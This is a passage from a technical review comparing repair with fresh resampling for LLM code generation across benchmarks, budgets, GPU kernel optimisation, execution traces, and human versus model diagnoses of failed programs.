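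Suppose also that the fresh prompt has 500 tokens, each repair prompt has 700, and an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token. The table shows how many fresh samples the user could draw for the price of the repair tree, which succeeds 68% of the time.

| What the budget counts | Fresh samples for the same budget | Their chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 20 | 64% |
| Output tokens | 25 | 72% |
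| Money, with the prompt billed for every sample | 24 | 71% |
| Money, with a shared prompt billed once | 34 | 83% |

Counting input toward the budget doesn't always hurt repair. In the third row, the baseline gets one fewer sample than in the second, because its prompt also counts each time. For APPS tasks that read from standard input, the preprint's prompt for a fresh program includes a much longer worked example than its repair prompt does, which may cancel out the added input from the failed program.

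*Sample More, Reflect Less* measured how much counting input tokens matters for a method in which the model draws eight answers to a mathematics problem and then picks the best. Because the model has to reread all eight, this method used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, while sampling with a majority vote used 0.22 to 0.37. With the smallest model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the vote beat picking the best answer by 7.7 points at equal output tokens and by 9.1 points at equal total tokens (input plus output).

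*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) allowed at most 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Within these limits, Reflexion did worst of the three methods compared on reasoning questions, and majority voting over repeated samples usually did best. That result doesn't transfer directly to programming, where tests can identify a correct answer that most samples miss.

### Waiting time

Resampling has its largest advantage when the budget is measured in waiting time. With enough hardware, a system can draw 25 fresh samples in about the time it takes to write one program, which is 150 tokens long in the example. The repair tree needs a second round, so it takes as long as writing 375 tokens in sequence. A chain of repairs, each based on the previous one, takes longer still. On a machine that can run only one sample at a time, the advantage from parallel sampling disappears, and waiting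 time depends mostly on the total number of output tokens.

Comparing by time can therefore give a different result from comparing by tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked language models by their efficiency on reasoning tasks, first using output tokens and then other measures. Using total tokens left the rankings almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.987, where 1 means the same order. With elapsed time, the correlation fell to 0.899 on one benchmark and 0.270 on another. The paper compared models, not repair and resampling, but its results show that token counts can be a poor guide to waiting time.

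### When each method stops

An equal budget also requires the same stopping rule for both methods. In the example, the model needs repairs only if all ten first programs fail, which happens 60% of the time. If it stops when a first program passes, the tree uses 2,847 output tokens on average, about the same as 19 fresh samples, and succeeds 68% of the time. Resampling can stop early too. Drawing ten samples, and then 15 more only if all ten fail, also uses 2,847 tokens on average and succeeds 72% of the time. Comparing repair with a fixed batch of 19 samples, which succeeds 62% of the time, would make repair look better again, because only repair could stop early.

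*How Many Tries Does It Take?* compared the token use of repair and resampling under different stopping rules. Repair stopped at the first passing program, while resampling always drew five programs. On HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B used 112,000 tokens for repair and 231,000 for resampling, or about 46,000 for one sample per task. In the repair run, the first program passed on 83% of tasks. If the first sample passed equally often in resampling, at most 17% of tasks would need the other four samples. Resampling that stopped at the first passing program would then use about 78,000 tokens, fewer than repair.

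By the same estimate, resampling uses fewer tokens than repair for the other three models in that comparison. The estimate assumes that samples for the failed tasks are of average length, but they would have to be more than twice that long to reverse the result. The paper's conclusion that repair always uses fewer tokens therefore probably depends on its stopping rule.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, every method could make up to eight attempts and stopped at the first success. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, generated 63,000 tokens when it resampled, 129,000 when it repaired programs from test output, and 345,000 when it also wrote a reflection. These totals depend partly on success rates, since a method that succeeds sooner makes fewer attempts. Even so, giving the three methods the same limit on attempts does not equalize the number of tokens they use.

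### Limits of the experiment

Olausson and colleagues acknowledge that drawing small trees from one large tree introduces statistical bias. All the small trees for a task come from the same 50 first programs, so an unlucky set of 50 affects every estimate for that task. The standard deviation of the pass rate was below 2 percentage points, but this measures variation only between small trees drawn for the same tasks. A different set of 300 problems could change the results by more.

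They also assume that every task comes with a full set of executable tests. They defend this by pointing to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the program, and suggest that models could generate tests where none exist. They didn't record how long the people in their diagnosis experiment spent on each program, so they can't compare the cost of human help with the cost of more samples.

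*How Many Tries Does It Take?* points out that all the models in the study date from 2022 and 2023. They are now well behind current models, which are better at both writing programs and repairing them. The first improvement favours resampling and the second favours repair, so we can't tell from the 2023 results which method benefits more.

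## Results with newer models and harder tasks

Results with stronger models are still mixed. On competitive programming problems with a budget of three programs, GPT-4o solved more by resampling, while two Llama 3.1 models solved more by repair. On tasks where the evaluator also measures a program's speed, repair did better in most comparisons but much worse in one.

### Competitive programming

The GPT-4o and Llama results come from Zheng, Decugis and colleagues' *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024). They used CodeContests, a benchmark of competition problems with 165 in its test set. In their repair loop, they give the model its failed program and the public tests it failed, with expected and actual outputs, and prompt it to try again. They stop when a program passes the public tests or the model has written three programs, then run the last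 program on the private tests.

Zheng and colleagues report pass n@k, the probability that at least one of n submitted programs is correct when the model may write k programs. Ordinary pass@k would count a session of three programs as one attempt. For pass 1@3, the model writes at most three programs and submits one under both repair and resampling. In the resampling baseline, the three programs are independent, and the submission is chosen by its results on the public tests. Both methods ran at the same temperature, which was 0.2 for the results below. Those results are percentages of problems solved. The reasoning prompts are instructions to produce intermediate work, such as a plan or a simple solution that the model then improves.

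| Model | One program | Three fresh samples | Up to two repairs | Three fresh samples, reasoning prompts | Up to two repairs, reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 31.8 | 40.1 |

Without reasoning prompts, repair added 6.1 points to GPT-4o's single-program score, 6.3 to the 70B model's and 7.6 to the 405B model's. Two more fresh samples added 10.6, 4.1 and 5.1 points respectively. GPT-4o did worse with repair than with resampling mainly because it gained much more from fresh samples than the other models did, while its gain from repair was similar to theirs. The table doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that resampling overtakes plain repair as models become more capable, because GPT-4o had the lowest single-program score of the three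 and the strongest model gained more from repair than from resampling.

Repair did better relative to sampling new programs as the budget grew. At temperature 1.0, the two methods tied for Llama 3.1 70B with a budget of three programs. Repair led by 1.5 points with 30 programs and 10 submissions, and by 2.7 points with 300 programs and 100 submissions. For the 8B model, repair went from 0.7 points behind to about 2 points ahead. A budget of 300 programs allows at least 100 repair sessions, each starting with a new program, so the result agrees with Olausson and colleagues' finding for trees with many first programs. Longer sessions didn't help. With 100 programs and 10 submissions, the 70B model did best when sessions stopped after three programs.

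Repair and fresh sampling also solve partly different problems. To collect training data, Zheng and colleagues ran 200 sessions with Llama 3.1 70B on each of about 13,000 problems, using reasoning prompts after failures. The model solved 7,238 problems at least once, including 1,105 only by repair and 485 only with a first program. The 1,105 figure overstates the advantage of repair, because each session had one first program and up to two repairs, and more fresh samples would have solved some of these problems. The 485 are less likely to result from too few attempts, since the model could make up to 400 repairs on each problem.

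With reasoning prompts, repair beat resampling for all three models. But after a second failure, these prompts have the model give a naive solution and then explain how to improve it, which is closer to writing a new program than to fixing a bug. This fits the authors' view that models fail competition problems mostly because they don't know how to solve them, and only rarely because of a slip in the code. The experiment had no condition that gave the same instructions without the failed program, so it can't show how much the failed program contributed. The budget also counts only programs, so it leaves out the reasoning text.

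### Seven models on HumanEval and MBPP

*How Many Tries Does It Take?*, by Johin Arimbur, reports that repair improved the scores of all seven models it tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. With up to four repairs, scores rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on a cleaned, 257-problem version of MBPP. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest final scores on both, at 96.3% and 93.8%. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain.

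These gains are again relative to a single program, and some of them have little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but it started at only 73.2%. Arimbur attributes the low start to the model's reasoning text, which sometimes prevented the software from extracting the code. In a pilot with 50 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at first and eight after repair, and the required input and output format again contributed to the initial failures. Fresh samples might have kept repeating a formatting mistake that repair could fix, but the pilot had no resampling condition to test this.

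Arimbur compared repair with five independent samples on HumanEval for four models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and the last column shows the reduction in total tokens.

| Model | First program | Five fresh samples | Up to four repairs | Tokens saved by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 79.9 | 76.8 | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 52% |
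| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 54% |

Only the smallest model did better with resampling. The token savings largely reflect the stopping rule discussed earlier, but the success rates don't.

Here the models differed mainly in how well they repaired. For all four models, fresh samples closed 39% to 47% of the gap between the first program's score and 100%. Repair closed 30% of that gap for the 8B model, 40% for Qwen3, 58% for Scout and 61% for the 70B model. On CodeContests, the yield of fresh samples varied most. Under the break-even rule, either the yield of repair or the yield of fresh samples can determine which method does better.

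Arimbur concedes that running repair at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8 is a flaw, and it could favour either method. A temperature of 0.8 may be too high for only five samples, which would hurt resampling. Temperature 0 could hurt repair, because each repair prompt contains only the latest program and its error. If the model returns the same failed program, the next prompt is identical and the reply will be nearly identical too, which wastes the remaining attempts. A third condition, with repair at 0.8, would separate the two effects.

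The differences are also no larger than the variation between runs. Repair beat resampling by four problems for the 70B model and by six for Scout. But when Arimbur reran the 70B model with the same repair prompt in a separate experiment on prompts, it solved five fewer problems after two repairs than in the main run. Scout's first-program score varied by up to six problems between runs with the same first prompt. The comparison is good evidence that repair by these three larger models is competitive with resampling on easy problems, but weak evidence that it is better.

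### Repairing and speeding up GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and does part of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices in a neural network. In *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), models rewrite 250 pieces of code from PyTorch, a standard neural network library, as kernels to make them faster. The evaluator checks each kernel's output on five random inputs and times it. A working kernel that runs more slowly than PyTorch counts as a failure, so refinement here includes speeding up working programs as well as repairing broken ones.

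Ouyang and colleagues gave two models ten calls per task, either for ten independent samples or for one chain in which each kernel builds on the last. They tested three versions of the chain. In the first, the model saw only its previous kernel. In the second, it also saw the execution results, including compiler errors, correctness checks and running time. The third added a profile that breaks the running time down by operation. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which at least one kernel was both correct and faster than PyTorch.

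| Tasks and model | Ten fresh samples | Chain, previous kernel only | Chain, with results | Chain, with results and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Single operations, DeepSeek-V3 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| Short sequences, Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Short sequences, DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Whole networks, Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
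| Whole networks, DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 14 | 22 | 14 |

Refinement wins five of the six cases in the paper's count, but that count uses the best of three versions in each case, and a user has to choose one in advance. The version with execution results and the version with the profile each won four cases, tied one and lost one. The version without execution results won one, tied one and lost four. That version had the same number of calls and also built on earlier kernels, so the execution results probably account for much of the benefit.

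With DeepSeek-V3, repair clearly lost to resampling on short sequences of operations, where fresh samples were unusually productive. They solved 4% of the tasks with one attempt, 14% with ten and 37% with a hundred. Samples did much worse on some single operations. On a group of 34 convolution tasks, the model produced no correct kernel in 100 attempts, so drawing more samples from the same prompt is unlikely to help much there. Across all single operations, the chain with the profile beat resampling by 19% to 11%.

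The most striking gain came from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which went from 36% to 72% on short sequences after ten calls with full feedback. The version without execution results reached 44%, and adding the results raised this to 62%, which is strong evidence that R1 used the feedback. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't sample R1 repeatedly, because its interface had no temperature setting, so their results don't show how it would have done with ten fresh samples.

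Feedback also helps only if the model knows the language well enough to act on it. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro refine kernels in CUDA, the usual language for NVIDIA processors, and in TVM IR, a compiler's internal language that is much rarer in public code. The share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose over iterations in CUDA but fell in TVM IR, even though the TVM IR prompts included help with syntax. Their loop keeps editing kernels that already work, so part of the decline may come from edits that broke them. A system that keeps its best version would avoid that loss but would still waste model calls on those edits.

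Even successful repair may not produce a good kernel. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), a benchmark of 176 tasks, refinement produced more working kernels, but the additional ones were weaker. Most of the edits were local fixes, which are unlikely to provide the new design that a slow kernel design usually needs.

### Whether fixing a broken kernel repays its cost

A system that searches for fast kernels can use each model call either to fix a broken kernel or to try another improvement to a working one. *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nagaitsev, Grbcic and colleagues, MLSys 2026) studied this choice with a limit of 300 model calls per task, including calls for fixes.

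The PIKE-B system keeps the four fastest kernels so far and asks the model for new versions of them, ten per round. If a new version fails, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it. Without the fixing step, the system discards the broken kernel and uses those calls to generate more versions of working ones. Skipping repair therefore means returning to an earlier working program, which preserves the system's progress, unlike fresh resampling.

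On 30 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIKE-B made the code 2.88 times as fast as PyTorch on average with fixing, and 1.98 times as fast without it. A second system, PIKE-O, reached 2.17 times with fixing and 2.15 without. PIKE-O makes smaller changes at each step and keeps several separate groups of programs for variety. Its programs needed fewer fixes, and 96.7% of them worked within the limit of five fixes, compared with 79.3% for PIKE-B.

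Nagaitsev and colleagues conjecture that aggressive optimisation creates the need for fixing. This makes sense, because discarding a program after a large edit may throw away a much faster design over one mistake, while discarding one after a small edit loses little. They didn't test this directly, since they never ran the more aggressive variants of PIKE-O without fixing. Those variants scored between 2.38 and 2.81 despite similar settings, so a difference of a few tenths may mean little, but the gap of 0.90 for PIKE-B is much larger.

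The better model for fixing kernels depended on whether the budget limited calls or dollars. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro for fixes alone cut the average cost of a fixing call from $0.15 to $0.04. With 300 calls per task, this lowered the speedup from 2.88 to 2.59. With $25 per task, it raised the speedup from 2.31 to 2.51 because the savings paid for more calls. PIKE-B without any fixing reached 1.79 on the same $25 budget, so fixing helped under a dollar limit as well as a call limit.

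### Building on programs that already work

Kernel optimisation is one case of program search, in which a model writes many programs and an evaluator scores them. Program search systems often use code evolution, which means they show the model earlier programs and ask it to improve them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares such systems with two much simpler methods. The independent baseline samples programs from one prompt and keeps the best. The sequential baseline generates programs in batches, and adds to each new prompt three programs and their scores, chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully. It therefore tests whether seeing earlier programs helps the model, but not whether the model can repair failed ones.

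At least one of the simple methods matched or beat the more elaborate systems in every domain tested. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, the sequential baseline found a better result than the independent one on four, a worse result on two, and an equal result on three. The sequential baseline generates fewer programs for the same budget because its prompts are longer. It did better on problems such as packing circles into a square, where a program can refine an earlier arrangement. It had no advantage on the kissing problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central one, although Gideoni and colleagues describe it as a problem where iteration should help. In 11 dimensions, both baselines found arrangements of 438 spheres, far below the 593 found by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

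The sequential baseline beat the independent one in seven of ten machine-learning competitions, each with a 24-hour limit. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. On ten hard optimisation problems with 50 programs each, the independent baseline had the better average, mostly because of one problem. The results slightly favour building on earlier programs, but not in every domain.

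The machine-learning competitions also provide a clear case for repair. Programs written from the task description almost never ran at first, because the descriptions left out small details of the data and the computing environment. Gideoni and colleagues therefore let the model debug every program until it ran, even in the independent baseline. Error messages could supply the missing details, which the model would have had to guess when writing a new program.

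For the mathematical problems, the search method mattered less than how the researchers posed the problem. When they rewrote one problem to allow a larger class of functions, the code-evolution system ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved on the earlier best result by much more than any of them had gained through search on the original version.

### Conditions that go with repair winning

The kind of failure seems to matter more than the difficulty of the task. Repair did well when fresh samples were likely to share a fault and the feedback could identify it, as with compiler errors, input formats and undocumented details of a dataset. Resampling did well when another attempt often succeeded, as it did for GPT-4o on CodeContests and DeepSeek-V3 on short sequences of operations. A hard benchmark can contain both kinds of failure. This pattern comes from a handful of experiments with different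 designs, so it needs a direct test that sorts failures by how often fresh samples repeat them and compares the two methods on each group.

Only the smallest models consistently do worse with repair than with resampling. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with repair on HumanEval, and also on CodeContests when it could write only three programs. Most of the results for small models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* also favor resampling. Among larger models, a higher score on the first attempt doesn't reliably go with a larger advantage for repair.

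A larger budget favours repair if part of it goes to new starting programs. This is why the 8B model's results on CodeContests reversed, even though its ability to repair did not change. Repair also does better when a failed program contains progress that took a lot of work to reach, as in PIKE-B, because sampling a new program would discard that progress.

These experiments leave open whether repair or resampling works better for reasoning models, which can check and correct a program before submitting it. Ouyang and colleagues had no resampling baseline for DeepSeek-R1. Arimbur left the Gemini models out of the resampling comparison because of the cost, and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The two studies that used Gemini 2.5 Pro at a fixed budget, one on kernels and one on program search, compared other strategies. None of the experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.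 Reasoning before the first answer could favour resampling by removing the simple bugs that are easiest to repair, or it could favour repair by improving diagnosis.

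## What test output reveals and how well models diagnose it

A repair can fail because the test output contains too little information to identify the fault, or because the model misinterprets it. Richer execution feedback can help with the first problem, while the second depends on who or what writes the diagnosis.

### Crashes and wrong answers

A crash usually happens close to its cause. If a program uses a variable that it never defined, Python stops at that line and prints the line number and the variable's name. Python can detect this error whatever the programmer intended, because the program has broken a rule of the language. A function that adds up the odd numbers in a list instead of the even ones breaks no such rule, so it runs to the end, and only a test with the correct total exposes the mistake. The result is called an assertion failure, after the `assert` statement in the test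 that compares the two totals. The error message points to that statement, wherever the fault is.

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) explains the difference with a 1992 model of software testing. A fault becomes visible only if the program runs the faulty line, the line corrupts a value, and that value reaches the output. A crash usually interrupts this sequence at the second step. An assertion failure comes after the third step, when the wrong value may already have passed through many correct lines.

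Repair rates also vary by type of error. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, the models eventually repaired about 77% of the HumanEval programs that failed with an undefined name, 66% of those with invalid syntax and 45% of those with an assertion failure. On the shorter MBPP problems, they repaired about 63% of the assertion failures. These rates don't justify choosing repair over resampling after a crash, because a new sample may avoid an undefined name as easily as a repair removes it.

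Most failures that remain after repair are wrong answers, which tests report as assertion failures. Adnan and Kuhn gave four Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, up to five repairs per task. Assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that make heavy use of libraries, 93% on 175 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, and all 40 remaining failures on HumanEval. In earlier runs on BigCodeBench, assertion failures were 47% of all errors from a 7-billion-parameter coding model and 55% from a 32-billion-parameter one. As models improve, they crash less often, and wrong answers make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

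### The information in a verdict, an output and a trace

Adnan and Kuhn measure execution feedback in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits, or five questions that each rule out half the remaining lines.

Let L be the location of the fault and o the feedback. The information that the feedback provides about the location is

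I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o),

where H(L) is the uncertainty about the location before the feedback, in bits, and H(L | o) is the average uncertainty afterwards. If an error message rules out all but 8 of the 32 lines and leaves those equally likely, 3 bits of uncertainty remain, so the message has provided 2.

A full trace includes the program's output, and the output determines the verdict. Information can only be lost along the way, because many different runs can lead to the same output and many different outputs to the same verdict. Therefore

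I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace).

A pass/fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, and usually far less. Suppose a model has to find the one correct edit among 1,000 equally likely candidates, which takes about 10 bits. If it tries one edit and the verdict is still "fail", it rules out one candidate and gains about 0.0014 bits. A model that repairs programs from verdicts alone therefore has to rely mainly on its own estimates of which edits are plausible.

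The inequality limits what each kind of feedback could reveal, but a model may gain much less. It may also gain something that this measure leaves out. The model already has the program, and if the test input is visible, it could in principle work out the entire trace, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from reading the trace except where the program calls code it cannot see. Real models, however, make mistakes when they simulate programs. In Adnan and Kuhn's example, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). With a trace, it can look up each value and only has to judge whether the value makes sense.

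The function `all_far_apart`, which wrongly compares each number with itself, shows what this saves. For the list [1.0, 2.0, 3.0], a trace in the form of comments might look like this:

```python
def all_far_apart(numbers, threshold):
    for a in numbers:                     # a = 1.0
        for b in numbers:                 # b = 1.0
            if abs(a - b) < threshold:
                return False              # reached in iteration 1
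    return True
```

The trace shows that the function stopped at its very first comparison, which the ordinary test output leaves the model to discover.

Adding detail can also make feedback harder to use. A loop that runs thousands of times may produce a trace too long for the model's context, and even a shorter trace can distract the model from the few values that matter. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) describes a system in which a model first picks suspicious places in the program, and the software then records values only there.

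### Inline traces against fresh samples

Some earlier systems also show models the values inside a running program. LDB splits the program into blocks and asks the model to check the values after each one. NExT trains models to reason about traces, which record these values as comments in the code. Adnan and Kuhn cite a study in which traces improved repair in only two of six configurations. Adnan and Kuhn tested whether traces are a better use of the budget than new samples.

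They started from tasks on which a Qwen2.5 model had failed with its first program and all five repairs, ending in an assertion failure. Across the four models, this gave 1,014 tasks from BigCodeBench, 40 from HumanEval and 449 from LiveCodeBench, counting a task once for each model that failed it. They then let each model write up to six more programs per task. In the resampling condition, all six were fresh samples. In the trace conditions, the model wrote a new first program and then up to five repairs. The repair prompt contained the failing input, the expected and actual outputs, and a trace of either the first failing test or every visible failing test. The table shows how many tasks each method solved.

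| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Six fresh samples | One trace | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, 7B | 320 | 84 | 93 | 76 |
| BigCodeBench, 14B | 258 | 64 | 85 | 68 |
| BigCodeBench, 32B | 222 | 45 | 63 | 66 |
| BigCodeBench, 72B | 214 | 34 | 58 | 51 |
| BigCodeBench, total | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval, total | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench, total | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

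On BigCodeBench, repair with one trace solved 29.5% of the tasks and fresh samples solved 22.4%. The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for repair with the trace, which does not match the paper's counts, although the counts for the four models add up to 299.

Repair with a trace beat resampling by more for the bigger models, mainly because resampling did worse. Fresh samples solved 26% of the tasks the 7B model had left unsolved, but only 16% of those the 72B model had left unsolved. With one trace, every model solved between 27% and 33%. The larger model's unsolved tasks are harder, and Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again when it gets no feedback. On LiveCodeBench, fresh samples solved seven more tasks than repair with one trace, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

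Adnan and Kuhn didn't rerun the ordinary repair loop, with error messages but no trace, from a new first program. They chose these tasks because one particular run had failed to solve them, so a rerun would have solved some of them too. The BigCodeBench results therefore show that repair with a trace can beat resampling, but not how much of the advantage comes from the trace.

The same problem affects the measurements of the model's behaviour. On BigCodeBench, the model returned its previous program unchanged in 28% of repairs in the original runs, compared with 8% when it had one trace. On HumanEval, the share fell from 23% to 6%. A selection of failed runs probably includes many in which the model was stuck, so some of this drop would be likely in any rerun. The share of repairs that made more tests pass also rose on BigCodeBench, from 13% to 17%.

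Unlike the other two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench has hidden tests, and when one fails the model is told only that it failed, with no trace. To see whether this explained the result, Adnan and Kuhn counted how often the models passed the public tests, where traces were available. The original loop did so on 27.8% of the tasks and repair with one trace on 28.5%, so hidden tests can't be the whole explanation. They think the models often chose the wrong algorithm or misread the problem, in which case the trace accurately records a program built on the wrong idea, but they didn't classify the failures to check this. Another possible reason is that competition programs are usually self-contained, whereas BigCodeBench programs call libraries whose code the model can't see, so their traces contain values the model couldn't have worked out.

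A trace makes each prompt longer, so it saves tokens only if the model needs fewer calls. If each call uses ρ times as many tokens, the number of calls must fall by at least 1 − 1/ρ to break even. On BigCodeBench, one trace raised the average from 1,795 to 2,061 tokens per call, so ρ was 1.15 and the break-even point was a 13% reduction. Calls fell by 16%, and total tokens fell by 3.9%. On LiveCodeBench, the break-even point was 17%, but calls fell by 3% and total tokens rose by 16.7%. Tracing every failing test made calls 50% to 70% longer and never saved tokens overall. Even the small savings from one trace overstate its benefit, because the original loop had used up all its calls on all these tasks, while any rerun, with or without a trace, would have stopped early on the tasks it solved.

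### Diagnoses from stronger models and from people

Olausson and colleagues tested the other limit. They left the test output alone and changed who interpreted it.

In one experiment, a weaker model wrote the programs and repairs, and a stronger model wrote the diagnoses from the same specification, program and error message. The pairs were Code Llama with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval and APPS, Code Llama with GPT-4 on HumanEval, and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on APPS. In every pairing and at every budget, repair with the stronger model's diagnoses beat both repair with the weaker model's own diagnoses and the same number of fresh samples. On APPS, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 had gained little or nothing from repair when they wrote their own diagnoses. So the weaker models could carry out many repairs that they couldn't work out themselves.

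A stronger model's explanation may go beyond diagnosis, though, and include ideas the weaker model lacked about how to solve the task. The budget also left out the cost of the stronger model. A user with access to GPT-4 could have asked it to write the programs instead, and the experiment doesn't compare the two options.

In the other experiment, GPT-4 and 16 people diagnosed the same 40 failed programs, with two people for each program. GPT-4 then wrote repairs from both sets of diagnoses. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed.

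| APPS problems | GPT-4's diagnoses | Human diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

Human diagnoses made repairs about 1.5 times as likely to succeed on introductory problems and four times as likely on competition problems. Even with these diagnoses, more than 85% of repairs on competition problems failed. Some of the diagnoses may have been poor, but GPT-4 probably also had trouble fixing the code when the diagnosis was good.

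Olausson and colleagues read all 160 diagnoses and judged that 32 of GPT-4's 80 were clearly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. This difference is large enough to explain almost the whole gap in repair success. If clearly wrong diagnoses never led to a successful repair, GPT-4's other 48 must have led to one about 56% of the time to produce the overall rate of 33.3%, and the other 73 human diagnoses about 58% of the time. The assumption is too strict, since a model can ignore bad advice, but the calculation suggests that GPT-4's diagnoses were about as useful as human ones when they were right.

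Olausson and colleagues also say that people are better than GPT-4 at suggesting large changes, such as a different algorithm, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among diagnoses that seemed correct, 29% of the human ones and 27% of GPT-4's proposed a large change. People expressed doubt in seven diagnoses, while GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human diagnoses contained pseudocode or more than one line of code, so the participants weren't just handing over solutions.

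### Written advice can make repair worse

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on the same faulty programs. Its 572 tasks come from HumanEval, CoderEval (functions from real projects) and SWE-bench Verified (bug reports from open-source projects). Some of the bugs are real, and others were introduced by software or a language model that altered correct code. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, made one attempt at each repair. The table shows their average success rate.

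| Feedback | Repairs that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Combination of the four kinds marked * | 63.6 |
| Advice from a model that had seen the correct solution * | 62.9 |
| Test output * | 57.9 |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." * | 53.1 |
| Warnings from a tool that checks code without running it * | 49.2 |
| Advice from a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8 |

The bare request to fix the code is a rough placebo control. Compared with it, test output added 4.8 percentage points, and advice from a model that hadn't seen the solution subtracted 4.3. In one example, a program passed too many arguments to a function. The test output showed the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. The written advice was about how the program loaded encryption keys, and the resulting repair added error handling but left the extra argument in place.

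The advice came from GPT-4o-mini, which was weaker than the best of the models it advised. The result shows that poor diagnoses can do harm, but not that strong models diagnose their own programs badly. When GPT-4o-mini could see the correct solution, its advice added 9.8 points over the bare request. That advice may have given away the answer, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on what GPT-4o-mini's advice could add. The study did not test resampling, so it can't show whether any of the six kinds of feedback made repair the better choice.

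*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 394 tasks in the benchmark's first version. Test output again led to the most repairs. GPT-4o repaired 60.4% of the programs with test output, 57.5% with the bare request and 50.2% with written advice from GPT-4o-mini. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 66.6%, 62.5% and 56.0%.

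The advantage of test output disappeared in Java. On 50 programs with planted logical errors, GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 after the bare request, 41 with test output and 37 with written advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. The Java tests checked only whether a condition was true, so a failure message usually didn't show the expected and actual values. Such a message adds little to a pass/fail verdict, so by the information argument it should add little to the model's success. The planted errors may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since GPT-4o-mini had created them. On another 50 programs that didn't compile, it repaired 47 with the compiler's messages and 46 after the bare request. With written advice it repaired only 39, significantly fewer than with either of the others.

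Writing a diagnosis from an actual error message can help a model repair a program. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* compared a minimal repair prompt with one that asked the model to explain what the error showed, what caused it and how to fix it. Within two repairs, Llama 3.3 70B fixed 20 of 26 failed programs with the longer prompt and 11 of 31 with the minimal one. Qwen3 32B fixed 12 of 17 with the longer prompt and 6 of 20 with the minimal one. Llama 3.1 8B gained little, fixing 19 of 56 with the longer prompt and 16 of 56 with the minimal one. Results vary by several problems from run to run, but the differences for the two larger models are probably too large to be only noise.

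The form of a diagnosis may matter as well as its accuracy. *Poison Valleys* (2026) reports that a wrong idea does more damage as a repair plan than as an explanation of the bug. A model can reject a wrong explanation or still choose a safe way to write the code, but if it follows a wrong plan, the mistake goes directly into the program.

### Newer models with and without a diagnosis

Newer models find some bugs without test output. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, gave GPT-5.2, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model faulty programs for BigCodeBench tasks. Some were correct programs in which people had planted small bugs. The models repaired 66% to 76% of these from the task and the code alone, and test output added at most 5 percentage points. Others were failed attempts by smaller models. The three models repaired only 13% to 20% of these without test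 output, but 45% to 50% with it.

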